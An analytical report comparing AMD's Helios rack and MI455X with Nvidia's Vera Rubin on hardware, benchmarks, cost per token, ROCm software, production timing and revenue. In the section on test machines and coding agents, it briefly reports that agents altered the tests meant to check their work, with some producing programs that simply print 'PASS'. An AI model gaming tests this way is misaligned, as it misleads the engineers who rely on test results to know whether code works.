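AMD's clearest lead is in memory capacity. A Rubin GPU has 288 gigabytes, the same as the MI450X. In the earlier example with a 70-billion-parameter model, that leaves room for about 165 conversations, compared with about 275 on the MI455X. If each chip serves 165 users, the MI455X is only about 6% faster, because it has about 6% more memory bandwidth. If both chips are full, the MI455X produces about 17% more tokens in total, but each user waits 18.5 milliseconds for a token, compared with 13.1 on Rubin.

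Nvidia's rack has 44 CPU cores per GPU and AMD's has 24. Even if a Venice core does 20% more work than a Vera core, as AMD estimates, the Vera Rubin rack has about 50% more CPU capacity. With the 256-core Venice, Helios would have more CPU capacity than the Vera Rubin rack.

Helios leads in scale-out bandwidth only if each GPU has a third network card. Shan and colleagues expect most customers to install two, which would give Helios the same 1,600 gigabits per second as Nvidia's rack.

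Nvidia divides the scale-up traffic among 36 switch chips in nine trays, so each GPU loses a ninth of its bandwidth if a tray fails, compared with a sixth in Helios. AMD counters that a rack with 12 larger switches has fewer chips, cables and connectors that can fail.

Helios also takes up twice the width for the same number of GPUs. In a new data center, power and cooling usually run out before floor space does, but the width could be a problem in an older building.

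### Network cards, the CPU link and storage

AMD attaches the scale-out network cards directly to the GPUs. According to StorageReview, which cites SemiAnalysis, Nvidia attaches them to the Vera CPU because the Rubin package doesn't have enough connections for both cards. Data leaving a Rubin GPU therefore crosses the link to the CPU and passes through Vera before it reaches a card, which adds some delay and uses some of the link's bandwidth.

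The link is fast enough to handle this. At full speed, each GPU's network traffic is 200 gigabytes per second in each direction. Two GPUs share a link that carries 900 gigabytes per second each way, so their network traffic would use 44% of its capacity. That leaves 250 gigabytes per second each way for each GPU, about twice the 128 gigabytes per second between an MI455X and its CPU.

A fast CPU link helps move waiting agents' KV caches to the CPU's memory. A 13-gigabyte cache would take about 0.1 seconds to move in Helios and about 0.03 seconds in Nvidia's rack, with both GPUs using the link. But an MI455X has 144 gigabytes more memory than a Rubin, so it should need to move caches less often.

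Nvidia also has the better connection to storage. Its network cards contain a small switch to which solid-state drives can attach, so a GPU can fetch data from a drive without involving the CPU. In Helios the drives attach to the Venice processor, and everything the GPUs read from them passes through it. This probably lowers peak speed only a little, because five current drives together deliver perhaps 70 to 140 gigabytes per second, far less than the 512 that the links to a tray's four GPUs can carry. But it adds delay and gives the CPU more work, which matters most for services that keep many agents' caches on drives.

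Nvidia's BlueField-4 card, which handles traffic to users and remote storage, runs at 800 gigabits per second, twice the speed of AMD's Salina. StorageReview also considers BlueField easier to program, because developers can use C and C++. Salina requires P4, a language for network hardware that few companies outside the large cloud providers know.

### Why the FP4 figures do not compare directly

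AMD claims that its MI455X has 15% more peak FP4 performance than Nvidia's Rubin, with 40.26 petaflops per GPU compared with 35. According to a footnote in AMD's launch statement (2026), the Nvidia figure is for dense arithmetic, in which the chip carries out every multiplication. Nvidia also advertises 50 petaflops for Rubin (Hart, 2026, *AMD MI455X Beats Nvidia on LLM Tokens per Dollar*). That figure is for inference and relies on hardware that compresses data to skip some of the work, so the real gain depends on the data. The MI455X is about 20% below the 50-petaflop figure.

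*AMD's Helios beats Nvidia on memory at rack level and on compute* (Amir, 2026) gives Helios the lead in compute per GPU but not per rack. Both racks have 72 GPUs, so a lead per GPU should also be a lead per rack. The comparison probably uses Nvidia's figure of 35 per GPU in the first case and 50 in the second.

AMD and Nvidia also count operations in different 4-bit number formats. In both AMD's MXFP4 and Nvidia's NVFP4, each number has a sign and one of eight sizes: 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 or 6. The formats differ in the scale factor that each block of numbers shares.

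| | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers in a block | 32 | 16 |
| Scale factor of a block | A power of two | An FP8 number, which can be a fraction such as 1.5 |
| Extra scale factor for the whole matrix | No | Yes, FP32 |
| Storage per number, with the block's scale | 4.25 bits | 4.5 bits |

Suppose the largest number in a block is 9 and another is 0.7. MXFP4 scales the block by 2, so the available sizes are 0, 1, 2, 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12. It stores 9 as 8 and 0.7 as 1. NVFP4 can scale the block by 1.5, which makes the sizes 0, 0.75, 1.5, 2.25, 3, 4.5, 6 and 9. It stores 9 exactly and 0.7 as 0.75.

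NVFP4's smaller blocks also help, because one unusually large number forces a coarse scale on its whole block. That affects 15 other numbers in NVFP4 and 31 in MXFP4. Smaller blocks use a little more memory, so a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 563 gigabytes in NVFP4 and 531 in MXFP4.

An NVFP4 operation is therefore somewhat more useful than an MXFP4 operation, because developers can use it in more places without making the model noticeably worse. But Shan and colleagues found in AMD's software that the MI455X, unlike the MI355X, can also calculate in NVFP4. They say NVFP4 is quickly becoming the usual format for published 4-bit models.

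In July AMD reported a measured FP4 speed of 20 petaflops, half the advertised peak, but did not say which kind of scaling it had used. To compare the racks fairly, a tester would have to run the same model on both, check that the answers are equally accurate, and count the tokens each one produces.

### What the benchmarks show

MLPerf, the best-known test of this kind, comes from the industry consortium MLCommons. In its Closed division, every company runs the same models under the same rules. For DeepSeek-R1, a system's answers must be at least 99% as accurate as those of the 16-bit model.

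Nvidia entered Vera Rubin for the first time in round 6.1 of MLPerf Inference, which MLCommons published in September 2026. Schilling's *MLPerf Inference v6.1* reports that AMD entered up to 512 of its older MI355X chips. The figures in the table are the DeepSeek-R1 totals from NVIDIA's *Data Center Deep Learning Product Performance Hub* divided by the number of GPUs. GB300 is Nvidia's previous rack.

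| Test | Time limits | GB300, tokens per second per GPU | Vera Rubin, tokens per second per GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | None | 9,393 | 16,435 |
| Server | First token within 2 seconds, then one every 80 milliseconds | 7,042 | 16,332 |
| Interactive | First token within 1.5 seconds, then one every 15 milliseconds | 3,612 | 9,066 |

Vera Rubin's advantage over GB300 grows from 1.75 times in the offline test to 2.5 times in the interactive one. NVIDIA's *MLPerf Benchmarks* advertises a gain of up to 3.7 times, which matches the interactive result for Qwen3-VL, a different model that also processes images. All the Vera Rubin results are preview submissions, MLPerf's category for systems that are not yet generally available.

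MLPerf has been of limited use for comparing AMD with Nvidia because companies choose which tests to enter. After round 6.0 in April 2026, The Decoder's *Nvidia sets new MLPerf records with 288 GPUs* (2026) called the results only partially comparable because Nvidia, AMD and Intel used different models, scenarios and system sizes. AMD did not enter the DeepSeek-R1 test. A representative said AMD intended to do so in the future, according to Kim's *Nvidia Wins MLPerf AI Inference Benchmarks While Google Is a No-Show Again*.

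AMD's offline DeepSeek-R1 result from October was 21,333 tokens per second per GPU. That is 29.8% more than Nvidia's 16,435, so the arithmetic behind AMD's claim of "up to 30%" is correct. Peddie points out that this was a laboratory measurement rather than an MLPerf submission, and advises buyers to compare the precision settings and software versions used for the two results.

The offline test also suits a rack with a lot of memory, which can process very large batches of requests together. Users of a chatbot or coding agent also care about delay. Vera Rubin loses less than 1% of its offline speed under the server test's delay limits and 45% under the interactive test's limits. AMD gave only an offline figure for Helios, so its lead could be smaller or larger in a live service.

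The hardware alone doesn't obviously account for a 30% lead. The MI455X has 15% more dense arithmetic throughput than Rubin and 6% more memory bandwidth. Larger groups of requests may explain part of the rest. AMD may also have compared Helios with a version of Rubin that has slower memory, which would explain another part. In November, AMD claimed that Helios had up to 20% more memory bandwidth than the Vera Rubin configuration it used for comparison, which would mean about 19.4 terabytes per second for each Rubin instead of the 22 that Nvidia advertises. Peddie doesn't explain the change.

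Software could also reverse the result within months. Nvidia says better software alone raised some of its results by up to 1.6 times between rounds 6.0 and 6.1. According to NVIDIA (2026), the same type of GB300 rack became up to 2.7 times as fast on the DeepSeek-R1 server test in six months, which cut the cost of each token by more than 60%. AMD compared its October software with an entry that Nvidia had prepared before mid-September, when Vera Rubin was still new. Nvidia does not appear to have answered AMD's figure directly, but it says its results have improved further since the September entries.

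### Is Helios cheaper per token?

AMD claimed at the July launch that Helios delivers up to 30% more tokens per dollar than Vera Rubin. This claim has weaker support because it relies on modeled rather than measured performance for both systems. AMD's engineers estimated how fast Helios would run Kimi K2 Thinking, an open Chinese model, with prompts of 32,000 tokens and answers of 8,000. They compared this with Nvidia's own modeled figures for Vera Rubin, averaged over low, medium and high speeds per user, and divided by a projected hourly price for each system.

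The calculation for each GPU is:

tokens per dollar = tokens per second × 3,600 ÷ price per hour

StorageReview reports that in AMD's model, Helios produces 10 to 15% more tokens per second than Vera Rubin. To turn that into 30% more tokens per dollar, AMD must have assumed that renting Helios costs about 12 to 15% less per hour. Roughly half of the claimed advantage therefore depends on forecast prices, which AMD's footnote doesn't list.

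The October measurement gives a better estimate, though only for offline work. Suppose either GPU rents for $6 an hour, a made-up price:

- Vera Rubin produces 16,435 × 3,600 ≈ 59 million tokens per hour, at about 10.1 cents per million
- Helios produces 21,333 × 3,600 ≈ 77 million tokens per hour, at about 7.8 cents per million

Nvidia's customers would have to pay 23% less per hour to get the same cost per token as on Helios. Nvidia earns large profits on its chips and could presumably afford to cut prices that much for customers it was afraid to lose.

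Both calculations assume that the rack is busy all the time. If it is idle for half the day, each token costs twice as much, so an operator who can keep Nvidia racks busier may pay less per token with them, even if the racks cost more. OpenAI and Meta also have warrants for AMD shares, which could reduce their real cost far more than any difference in speed.

Futurum Group's *AMD Helios Reaches Parity with Vera Rubin NVL72* concluded from the launch that the two racks were about equal, and noted that AMD had modeled the comparisons itself. It is still reasonable to consider the hardware about equal. The October result shifts the estimate toward AMD for bulk work, such as summarizing millions of documents overnight, but provides little evidence about services where users expect fast replies.

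### How far ROCm has caught up with CUDA

CUDA is Nvidia's software for programming its GPUs. It includes libraries such as cuDNN for neural networks, NCCL for communication between GPUs and TensorRT for inference. Nvidia has tuned these for years, and Hart notes that most major AI software supports CUDA first. Buyers of an Nvidia rack can therefore expect newly published models to run well on it almost immediately. AMD's counterpart, ROCm, is largely open source.

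Most developers build and train models in PyTorch and serve them to users with programs such as vLLM and SGLang. They never write CUDA or ROCm code themselves. To win these developers, AMD needs this software to run fast and correctly on its chips, but it doesn't need to copy everything in CUDA.

Shan and colleagues use ROCm every day and say they report more bugs in it than anyone else. Their firm once gave AMD a 0% chance of closing the gap with Nvidia. In July 2026 they gave AMD "a great chance of success", provided it could speed up production of Helios racks and give its programmers enough stable test machines.

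They based this on how quickly AMD had begun to improve its software. In under 30 days, AMD made the open model Kimi K2.5 up to 18 times as fast for individual users. AMD (2026) reported a larger gain with DeepSeek V4, which ran over 100 times as fast on the MI355X within a month of the model's release. But this also means that the first version ran at less than 1% of the speed the chip could deliver. Customers who wanted the new model in its first weeks would have been much better off with a chip on which it already worked.

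AMD has more trouble when customers combine several techniques. Large services often process prompts on one group of GPUs and generate tokens on another, because prompts need more arithmetic and generation needs more memory bandwidth. They may also spread a model's experts over many GPUs and store its parameters at 4 bits. AMD had made each technique work separately, but combinations often failed.

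Some of the failures produced wrong answers. Before March 2026, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to zero on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics, with one combination, while a simpler setup scored above 95%. AMD fixed that error. In July, a different setup still scored about 80% instead of 94% when it handled 64 requests at once. An operator who measured only speed would have missed both problems.

Software for Helios itself was at an early stage at the launch. AMD said in July that PyTorch, vLLM and SGLang were "already enabled" on the MI455X. Shan and colleagues examined the public code that week and found much less:

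- PyTorch's support depended on a version of ROCm that AMD had not released
- SGLang's developers built a version for the chip every night but did not test it on one
- none of the public software could spread a model's experts across the rack, which is one of the main reasons to link 72 GPUs

AMD and its largest customers may have had better private versions. The October measurement suggests that AMD has since made a lot of progress, at least with one model in its own laboratory.

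### Test machines and coding agents

Programmers who change a large program run automatic tests to make sure they haven't broken anything. Testing ROCm this way requires AMD GPUs, and Shan and colleagues say AMD's engineers complain most about not having enough of them. AMD rents some of the machines it uses for testing temporarily from cloud companies, so its teams have to keep moving their tests between providers.

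The team that adapts vLLM for AMD had hoped to match, by the July event, 90% of the tests that a change must pass on Nvidia chips. AMD's managers then moved some of the team's machines to other projects, and the team missed its target. AMD was adding 2,000 MI355X chips for its developers that month and planned to add 6,000 more accelerators later in the year. Even then, Shan and colleagues expected AMD's developers to have less than a tenth of the stable capacity that Nvidia's developers use.

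Nvidia has more programmers than AMD, so AMD is having AI agents do more of the work. In July it announced ROCm.ai, a set of tools that helps coding agents such as Claude and Codex install, debug and speed up software on AMD chips. According to StorageReview, AMD says the new software on average makes inference 3.3 times as fast as ROCm 7 does on the same hardware, and training 2.4 times as fast. In a live demonstration, an agent increased the throughput of the MiniMax M3 model by 38%. AMD and Anthropic also agreed to use Claude to develop ROCm.

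Some outside evidence suggests that this works. Tom Brown, Anthropic's head of compute, described using Claude over a weekend to get the company's inference software running on AMD hardware. Shan and colleagues have 2.5 engineers on their own benchmark project, and they now use agents to find and fix bugs in vLLM and SGLang when a new model comes out. They say this would have been impossible three to six months earlier. ROCm may suit agents particularly well because they can read and change most of its source code.

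AMD had to add safeguards after agents altered the tests meant to check their work, and its tools now look for programs that simply print "PASS". Reliable testing on real chips therefore becomes more important as agents write more of the code. One engineer may supervise dozens of agents, and each needs GPUs to try out its changes, so the shortage of test machines could cancel much of the benefit of using them. Nvidia can use the same agents and has far more machines for them.

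How much this matters depends on the buyer. The main customers for Helios are AI labs and cloud companies, which employ engineers who can fix AMD's software for the few models they run at very large scale. StorageReview expects businesses that want a finished system to stay with Nvidia for now.

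## Did Helios arrive on time, and how far behind Nvidia is AMD?

The first Helios racks reached customers only a few months after the first Vera Rubin racks, but AMD is much further behind in sales. At CES, AMD promised to launch Helios later in 2026, while Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said that Vera Rubin was already in production. The two statements suggested that AMD was most of a year behind, but they described different stages of the work.

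"Production" can mean several things for an AI rack. TSMC makes the chips and packages them with their memory. Other companies then build and test the trays and racks, and customers run their own tests before accepting delivery. In February, Tom's Hardware's *AMD denies report of MI455X delays* reported that Nvidia's chips were in mass production, but that Nvidia still had to finish the rack design and qualify it with customers. It also quoted a note from the investment bank Evercore ISI, which passed on a rumor that Nvidia's shipments could begin by the end of June, three to six months ahead of schedule. That would put the scheduled start in the second half of 2026, the same as AMD's.

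### The February dispute over a delay

SemiAnalysis, the research firm where Shan and colleagues work, predicted in February that AMD would build only engineering samples and small numbers of Helios racks in the second half of 2026. It expected "manufacturing delays" to push mass production and the first "production tokens", meaning output for real use rather than tests, to the second quarter of 2027.

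Anush Elangovan, who leads AMD's software development, quickly called the assessment wrong and wrote on X that Helios was "On target for 2H 2026". His reply didn't really contradict the prediction, because SemiAnalysis also expected some racks in that half-year and the disagreement was about how many.

Forrest Norrod, the head of AMD's data center business, said on a conference call that he was "highly confident of ramping Helios in high volume" before the end of the year, according to The Next Platform's *AMD Says “Helios” Racks And MI400 Series GPUs On Track*. He also rejected a rumor that the racks had a cooling fault, saying "We have no significant thermal issue."

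The Next Platform found the prediction puzzling because AMD had not mentioned a delay when it reported its results on 3 February. A delay of that size would have mattered to investors, and AMD could have got into trouble with the US securities regulator for hiding it. This is a fair argument against a missed launch date, but a weaker one against a slow start to production, since AMD had not publicly promised a specific number of racks.

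AMD said it was confident about the cooling because engineers had tested it long before the real chips were ready. Doug Huang, a co-founder of ZT Systems who now works for AMD, said they had put hot plates in place of the CPUs and GPUs to check that everything would fit and that the liquid would carry away enough heat. They also tested each component, then the assembled racks, and simulated the journey to the customer. But hot plates can't send data, so the tests with them could not show whether thousands of high-speed connections would work reliably with the finished chips.

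Tom's Hardware wondered whether UALink was to blame, because Astera Labs, a supplier of connection chips, expected UALink systems to reach volume only in 2027. That seems unlikely, because SemiAnalysis's prediction was about the UALoE version of Helios, which uses Ethernet switches that were already available.

### From the launch to the first working racks

AMD launched Helios on 23 July 2026 at its Advancing AI event in San Francisco. "Helios is in full production," Su said, according to The Straits Times' *AMD says its newest AI server is in full production* (2026), but shipments would start only at the end of the third quarter. AMD, too, announced full production about two months before it expected to deliver anything.

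Sachin Katti, who leads computing strategy at OpenAI, told the audience that his company would deploy Helios "at massive scale starting towards the end of this year" and speed up deployment through 2027. Anthropic had agreed the day before to start deploying it in the first half of 2027. Su forecast that the market for computing chips and systems would grow from about $365 billion in 2025 to $2 trillion by 2030, including $1.4 trillion from AI accelerators.

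AMD also announced that it would combine Helios with processors from Cerebras, which makes each chip from an entire silicon wafer. Shan and colleagues describe the plan as dividing prompt processing and token generation between the two systems, for services that need extremely fast replies. So even at launch, AMD did not present Helios as the best machine for every kind of inference.

On 3 November, Su told analysts that AMD had begun shipping the MI455X "in volume" in the third quarter. Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle had brought their first racks online, according to Kovar, and customers were "running their latest models and workloads on Helios". HPE, Dell, Lenovo and Supermicro were due to start shipping their own Helios systems by the end of the year, and Su expected the number in use to rise substantially.

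Reports about Meta describe slightly different progress. According to Wheatley, Meta announced in late October that its first AMD racks were running. He calls them Helion racks, but probably means Helios, because AMD had only just announced Helion and had not yet shipped it. *AMD, 데이터센터 매출 97%↑…리사 수 "내년 매출 80% 이상 성장* (박, 2026) cites an early November Reuters report that Meta was testing early systems.

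AMD therefore kept the promise Su made at CES, and it launched the rack in the third quarter, as it had planned in November 2025. The SemiAnalysis prediction has been less accurate so far, though its most important part cannot be judged yet.

| SemiAnalysis prediction | What had happened by early December 2026 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only samples and low volume in the second half of 2026 | AMD shipped chips in volume, but has not said how many racks | Undecided |
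| First production tokens by the second quarter of 2027 | Five customers had racks online by 3 November | Probably wrong |
| Mass production by the second quarter of 2027 | AMD expected a large increase in the fourth quarter of 2026 | Undecided |

The second part is probably wrong, but this is not certain because Su did not say whether the five customers were using Helios to answer real users' questions. A company can run its latest model on a new machine purely as a test, as Meta may have been doing. But it would be surprising if none of the five had served any real users by the end of 2026, which is several months before SemiAnalysis expected that to happen.

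The other two parts depend on how many complete racks AMD and its partners can build. High chip shipments wouldn't be enough to show this, because chips can wait at a rack builder until the cables, switches and other parts are ready. For the same reason, it is too early to judge Norrod's opposite forecast of high volume in 2026. AMD's fourth-quarter results should make the answer clearer.

### Why the racks are hard to build

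In July, Shan and colleagues reported that Helios rack production was starting slowly. Drawing on checks with suppliers and their own analysis of the design, they described problems with the wiring rather than the cooling. Norrod's denial in February may therefore have been correct.

The first problem is the flyover cables, which run above the circuit boards. Each compute tray has up to 12 of them between the GPUs and the scale-out network cards, one for each card. They have to fit in a tray about 4.4 centimeters high, alongside power cables and coolant tubes. The problem is worse in the switch trays, which each have 1,728 pairs of wires between the rear connectors and the two switch chips.

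Six switch trays make 10,368 pairs per rack, so even a very low fault rate can leave many racks with a faulty pair. If one pair in 10,000 were faulty (a made-up rate), the chance that a new rack had no faulty pair would be e^(−10,368/10,000), or about 35%, and workers would have to find and repair at least one fault in almost two-thirds of racks. At one in 100,000, about 90% of racks would have no fault. A manufacturer gets from the first rate to the second mostly by building many racks and learning where the faults occur.

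Shan and colleagues estimate that the flyover cables cost about $24,600 per rack and the copper backplane that joins the trays about $44,400, together between 1% and 1.5% of Futurum's estimated price for the rack. The main problem is the time needed to install the cables and find the bad ones, while GPUs worth far more stand idle.

Retimers are the second problem. AMD's GPUs have more difficulty than Nvidia's in sending and receiving 200 gigabits per second on each copper lane. Shan and colleagues attribute this either to poorer circuits or to AMD's decision to make the same connections work with several different protocols. Up to 85% of the scale-up connections therefore need a retimer. The arithmetic fits their figure of more than 550 retimers per rack, if each one handles eight lanes:

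- 72 GPUs × 72 lanes = 5,184 lanes
- 85% of 5,184 ≈ 4,406 lanes
- 4,406 ÷ 8 ≈ 551 retimers

Each retimer uses power, adds another part that can fail and needs tuning when engineers start up a rack. Nvidia's backplane has none.

Shan and colleagues also mention reliability problems in the Helios backplane but give no failure rate. Finding the cause of a bad connection may be slow because the parts come from several companies. AMD designs the GPU, Broadcom supplies the retimer and the switch chip, and others make the cables. AMD could not easily replace Broadcom, since no other company was selling a suitable switch chip.

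Nvidia's earlier GB200 and GB300 racks also had flyover cables, which caused enough manufacturing difficulty that Nvidia designed Vera Rubin's compute trays without cables. By the time Nvidia announced the change, it was too late for AMD to copy it. Nvidia says that assembling a compute tray now takes one minute instead of hours (郑, 2026, *英伟达披露Vera Rubin最新进展，芯片已交付OpenAI等企业*). The figure is Nvidia's own and covers only one step in building a rack, but the advantage is plausible because Vera Rubin is Nvidia's third generation of racks with 72 GPUs, while Helios is AMD's first.

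Despite these difficulties, AMD evidently delivered working racks to five demanding customers within about three months of the SemiAnalysis article. It is harder to tell whether the difficulties still limit production, because AMD has not published how many racks it builds or what share pass their tests on the first attempt.

### AMD's results and its plans for 2027

AMD's sales grew quickly even before Helios could contribute much. In the second quarter of 2026, its data center revenue was $6.7 billion, more than twice that of a year before. AMD said at the time that Helios was beginning "to ramp". S&P Global (2026) reported that AMD then raised its growth forecast for the whole year to well above its earlier target of 35%. But AMD also invested $808 million in buildings and equipment that quarter, much more than the $309 million analysts had expected.

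AMD's data center revenue rose 97% from a year earlier to $8.5 billion in the third quarter. The data center business's operating profit rose from $1.1 billion to $2.9 billion, according to Blackwood (2026), in *AMD reports third-quarter revenue of $13.4 billion, up 45% Y-Y*. Nvidia's data center revenue grew even faster from a much higher level.

| | AMD | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Quarter ended | September 2026 | 25 October 2026 |
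| Total revenue | $13.4 billion | $115.8 billion |
| Data center revenue | $8.5 billion | $107.6 billion |
| Data center growth over a year | 97% | 110% |
| Forecast of total revenue for the next quarter | $17 billion | $130 billion |
| Forecast of total growth for the next financial year | More than 80% | 75% |

Nvidia's data center business was 12.6 times the size of AMD's, compared with 11 to 12 times at the end of 2025. So AMD fell slightly further behind in relative terms, even though it nearly doubled its sales over the year. Forecasts suggest this may change. Wheatley (2026), in *Business as usual for Nvidia as it beats expectations*, reported that Nvidia forecast 75% growth for its next financial year, which ends in January 2028. AMD expects to grow a little faster in 2027, though mostly because it starts from a smaller base.

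AMD forecasts revenue of $17 billion for the fourth quarter of 2026, plus or minus 3%. That is $3.6 billion more than in the third quarter, and Su attributed the expected acceleration to Helios and Venice. AMD also expects its gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct costs of its products, to slip from 56% to about 55%.

The forecast gives a rough idea of how many racks AMD might ship. At Futurum's estimate of $5 million to $5.5 million each, $3.6 billion would pay for about 650 to 720 racks. The actual increase is probably smaller because part of the money will come from Venice and other processors. It could be larger if AMD sells fewer of its older GPUs or receives only part of the price of racks that other companies assemble.

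That would be a respectable number for a first product, but AMD needs to build racks much faster in 2027. In a question to Su on the November call, an analyst put the planned deployments for that year at roughly 3 gigawatts. Su did not dispute the figure in Kovar's account. If all of that power were for Helios racks drawing 245 kilowatts each, it would be enough for:

- 3,000,000 ÷ 245 ≈ 12,200 racks, or about 880,000 GPUs
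- 12,200 ÷ 52 ≈ 235 racks per week

Even 720 racks in a quarter would be only 55 per week, so AMD and its partners would have to average more than four times that rate throughout 2027. The wiring matters so much because workers can repair faults by hand in a few dozen racks a week, but would find it much harder to do so in several hundred.

The 3 gigawatts may not all become revenue in 2027. 박 reports that Su expects total revenue to grow by more than 80% that year, with about 80% of it from data centers. AMD's 2026 revenue should be about $52 billion, so 80% growth would bring it to about $94 billion in 2027, including $75 billion from data centers. At Futurum's price, 12,200 racks would take up $61 billion to $67 billion of that $75 billion, leaving only $8 billion to $14 billion for server processors, whose sales AMD expects to double. AMD probably receives less per rack than Futurum estimates,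 or some of the planned racks will arrive after 2027. Meta's racks with half-size chips could also lower the average price.

Su said that AMD had secured the wafers, packaging and memory it needs, and that it knew which data centers the GPUs were going to. These assurances address two common causes of delay, parts shortages and a lack of buildings with enough power. They give little indication of how quickly factories can turn the parts into reliable racks.

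### How many months separate AMD from Nvidia?

Nvidia increased production of the parts for Vera Rubin in the spring of 2026. *The World's Top Cloud Providers Are Now Getting NVIDIA's Vera Rubin NVL72* (Mujtaba, 2026) reports that the first racks were on their way to cloud companies by 17 June. On 21 July, two days before AMD launched Helios, Nvidia said racks were running at CoreWeave, Google, Microsoft and Oracle.

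The first shipments that counted as revenue followed in August, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia expects to sell $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems in Q3*. The June deliveries were presumably early machines for testing. Patrizio (2026) reported on 1 October, in *CoreWeave brings Nvidia Vera Rubin, AI tools to its cloud services*, that customers could use Vera Rubin through CoreWeave's cloud.

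The size of AMD's delay depends on which of these events one compares.

| Event | Vera Rubin | Helios | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First shipments for revenue | August 2026 | End of September 2026, as planned in July | 1 to 2 months |
| Racks running at several large customers | By 21 July 2026 | By 3 November 2026 | About 3 months |
| Supermicro starts shipping | Late September 2026 | Fourth quarter of 2026, as planned | Up to 3 months |
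| First quarter of volume sales, if AMD is right | August to October 2026 | October to December 2026 | About 2 months |
| First quarter of volume sales, if SemiAnalysis is right | August to October 2026 | April to June 2027 | About 8 months |

The Supermicro row compares the same manufacturer's work on both racks. ServerNews' *Supermicro начала поставки NVIDIA Vera Rubin NVL72 с CDU на 1,8 МВт* (2026) reported that Supermicro had begun shipping Vera Rubin by 29 September. The gap between its Vera Rubin and Helios shipments will depend on when in the fourth quarter it ships its first Helios racks.

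AMD was one to three months behind with its first racks and two to eight months behind in volume. A few months matter less to a buyer whose rack orders span several years than to a company that needs computing power immediately. But the two volume rows compare very different quantities. Shilov (2026) reports in *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* that Vera Rubin brought in $20 billion in its first quarter of sales. That was more than AMD's data center business earned in all of 2025.

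AMD does not report MI455X sales separately, but its data center revenue rose by about $1.8 billion between the second and third quarters of 2026. Part of that increase came from server processors, so unless sales of AMD's older products fell, the MI455X brought in less than $1.8 billion. That is less than a tenth of what Vera Rubin brought in during its first quarter.

By this measure, AMD is more than a year behind. Su's outlook for 2027 implies average data center revenue of about $19 billion per quarter, including all server processors, so AMD is unlikely to sell $20 billion of accelerators in a quarter before the end of 2027.

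Nvidia's lead might have been larger without its own delay. Shan and colleagues say Nvidia demanded faster HBM4 to narrow AMD's lead in memory bandwidth, and that this held back Rubin's output, although the suppliers had solved the problem by July. Shan and colleagues still expected Vera Rubin to produce tokens on a large scale before Helios, and its sales since then support that forecast.

The next comparison will come in 2027. In March 2025, Nvidia scheduled Rubin Ultra, a larger version of Rubin, for the second half of that year. Huang resigned in November 2026, but Colette Kress, the finance chief who temporarily replaced him, said in Nvidia's results that "our roadmap is on track". AMD also plans to launch its MI500 chips in 2027 but has not named a quarter. To meet that date, its engineers will have to prepare a new rack while its partners are still learning to build the first one in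 large numbers.

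## What does the claim of a 1,000-fold gain for the MI500 mean?

AMD says the MI500 will bring up to 1,000 times the AI performance of the MI300X, but it is comparing a rack of MI500s with eight MI300Xs. Much of the gain comes from adding GPUs and using fewer bits per number. AMD left out so many details that meeting the claim could require a single MI500 to be seven times as fast as the MI455X, or hardly faster at all.

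### What AMD compared

At CES, Su promised a "1000 times increase in AI performance over the last four years", according to Tom's Hardware's *AMD unwraps Instinct MI500 boasting 1,000X more performance versus MI300X*, which noted that AMD had not exactly defined the comparison. AMD's press release compared the MI500 series with "MI300X GPUs", and Constellation Research reported this as a comparison between GPUs. If that reading were right, one MI500 would reach at least 1.3 exaflops, almost half the FP4 speed of a Helios rack.

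AMD explained the basis for the claim in a footnote to the release. In December 2025, its engineers projected the peak theoretical speed of an "AI Rack" with MI500 chips and compared it with that of "an AMD Instinct MI300X platform", a board with eight MI300X chips that server makers build into their machines. The 1,000-fold gain is therefore a ratio of two calculated peaks, and the peak for the MI500 rack was a forecast.

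### How fast the rack would have to be

*AMD Advancing AI* (Chen, Patel and Nishball, 2025) lists the MI300X's peak speed as 1.307 petaflops at FP16, and an AMD white paper lists 2.6 petaflops at FP8. For the platform of eight GPUs, an AMD data sheet lists 10.5 petaflops at FP16 and 20.9 at FP8. A 1,000-fold gain would give the same numbers in exaflops. The table also shows what each MI500 would have to contribute if the rack held 72 GPUs, like Helios, or 256, as several analysts expect.

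| Precision used for the MI300X | Speed of the MI500 rack | Per GPU, with 72 | Per GPU, with 256 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP16 | 10.5 exaflops | 145 petaflops | 41 petaflops |
| FP8 | 20.9 exaflops | 291 petaflops | 82 petaflops |

The MI455X reaches 40 petaflops at FP4. AMD did not disclose the number of GPUs or the precision it used for either system, so it could have meant any of these four results.

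The MI500 figure is very probably for FP4, which the MI300X does not support. A 1,000-fold gain would be much harder to reach if both chips were measured at FP8. Even in a system with 256 GPUs, each MI500 would need to deliver 82 petaflops at FP8, four times as much as the MI455X.

AMD's claim for an earlier chip gives a hint about the MI300X side. AMD advertised the MI355X platform as having up to four times the peak performance of the MI300X platform, partly because of the number formats it supports. A brochure from AMD lists 20.1 petaflops at FP16, 40.3 at FP8 and 80.5 at FP4 for eight MI355X chips. Compared with the MI300X platform, that gives:

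- 80.5 ÷ 20.9 = 3.9 times, for FP4 against FP8
- 80.5 ÷ 10.5 = 7.7 times, for FP4 against FP16
- 40.3 ÷ 20.9 = 1.9 times, for FP8 on both sides

Only a comparison of FP4 with FP8 fits the advertised "up to 4X". If AMD used the same method again, the MI500 rack would have to reach 20.9 exaflops. An estimate in the AnandTech forum's *CDNA 6 / Instinct MI500 series thread*, based on FP16 instead, is about 10.5 exaflops, from a rack with twice as many GPUs as Helios, each 1.75 times as fast. That also works, and would be an ordinary improvement from one generation to the next.

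### More GPUs, fewer bits and faster chips

Helios is already a good part of the way there. Its 2.9 exaflops at FP4 are 277 times the speed of an MI300X platform at FP16, or 139 times its speed at FP8. The larger number is the product of three gains:

- more GPUs: 72 ÷ 8 = 9 times
- fewer bits per number: 40.26 petaflops at FP4 ÷ 5.03 at FP16 = 8 times
- a faster chip at the same precision: 5.03 ÷ 1.307 = 3.85 times

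The chip itself therefore contributes less than a factor of four. The MI455X also draws up to 2,500 watts, compared with 750 for the MI300X from 2023. It does only about 15% more operations per watt than the MI300X at FP16, but 2.3 times as many at FP8, where AMD concentrated its effort.

In a sales document for Helios, AMD (2026) says the MI455X is more than four times as fast as the MI355X even at 16 bits, which would mean about 10 petaflops. That is hard to reconcile with the 5.03 petaflops in the MI455X's published specifications, and the calculation here uses the lower number.

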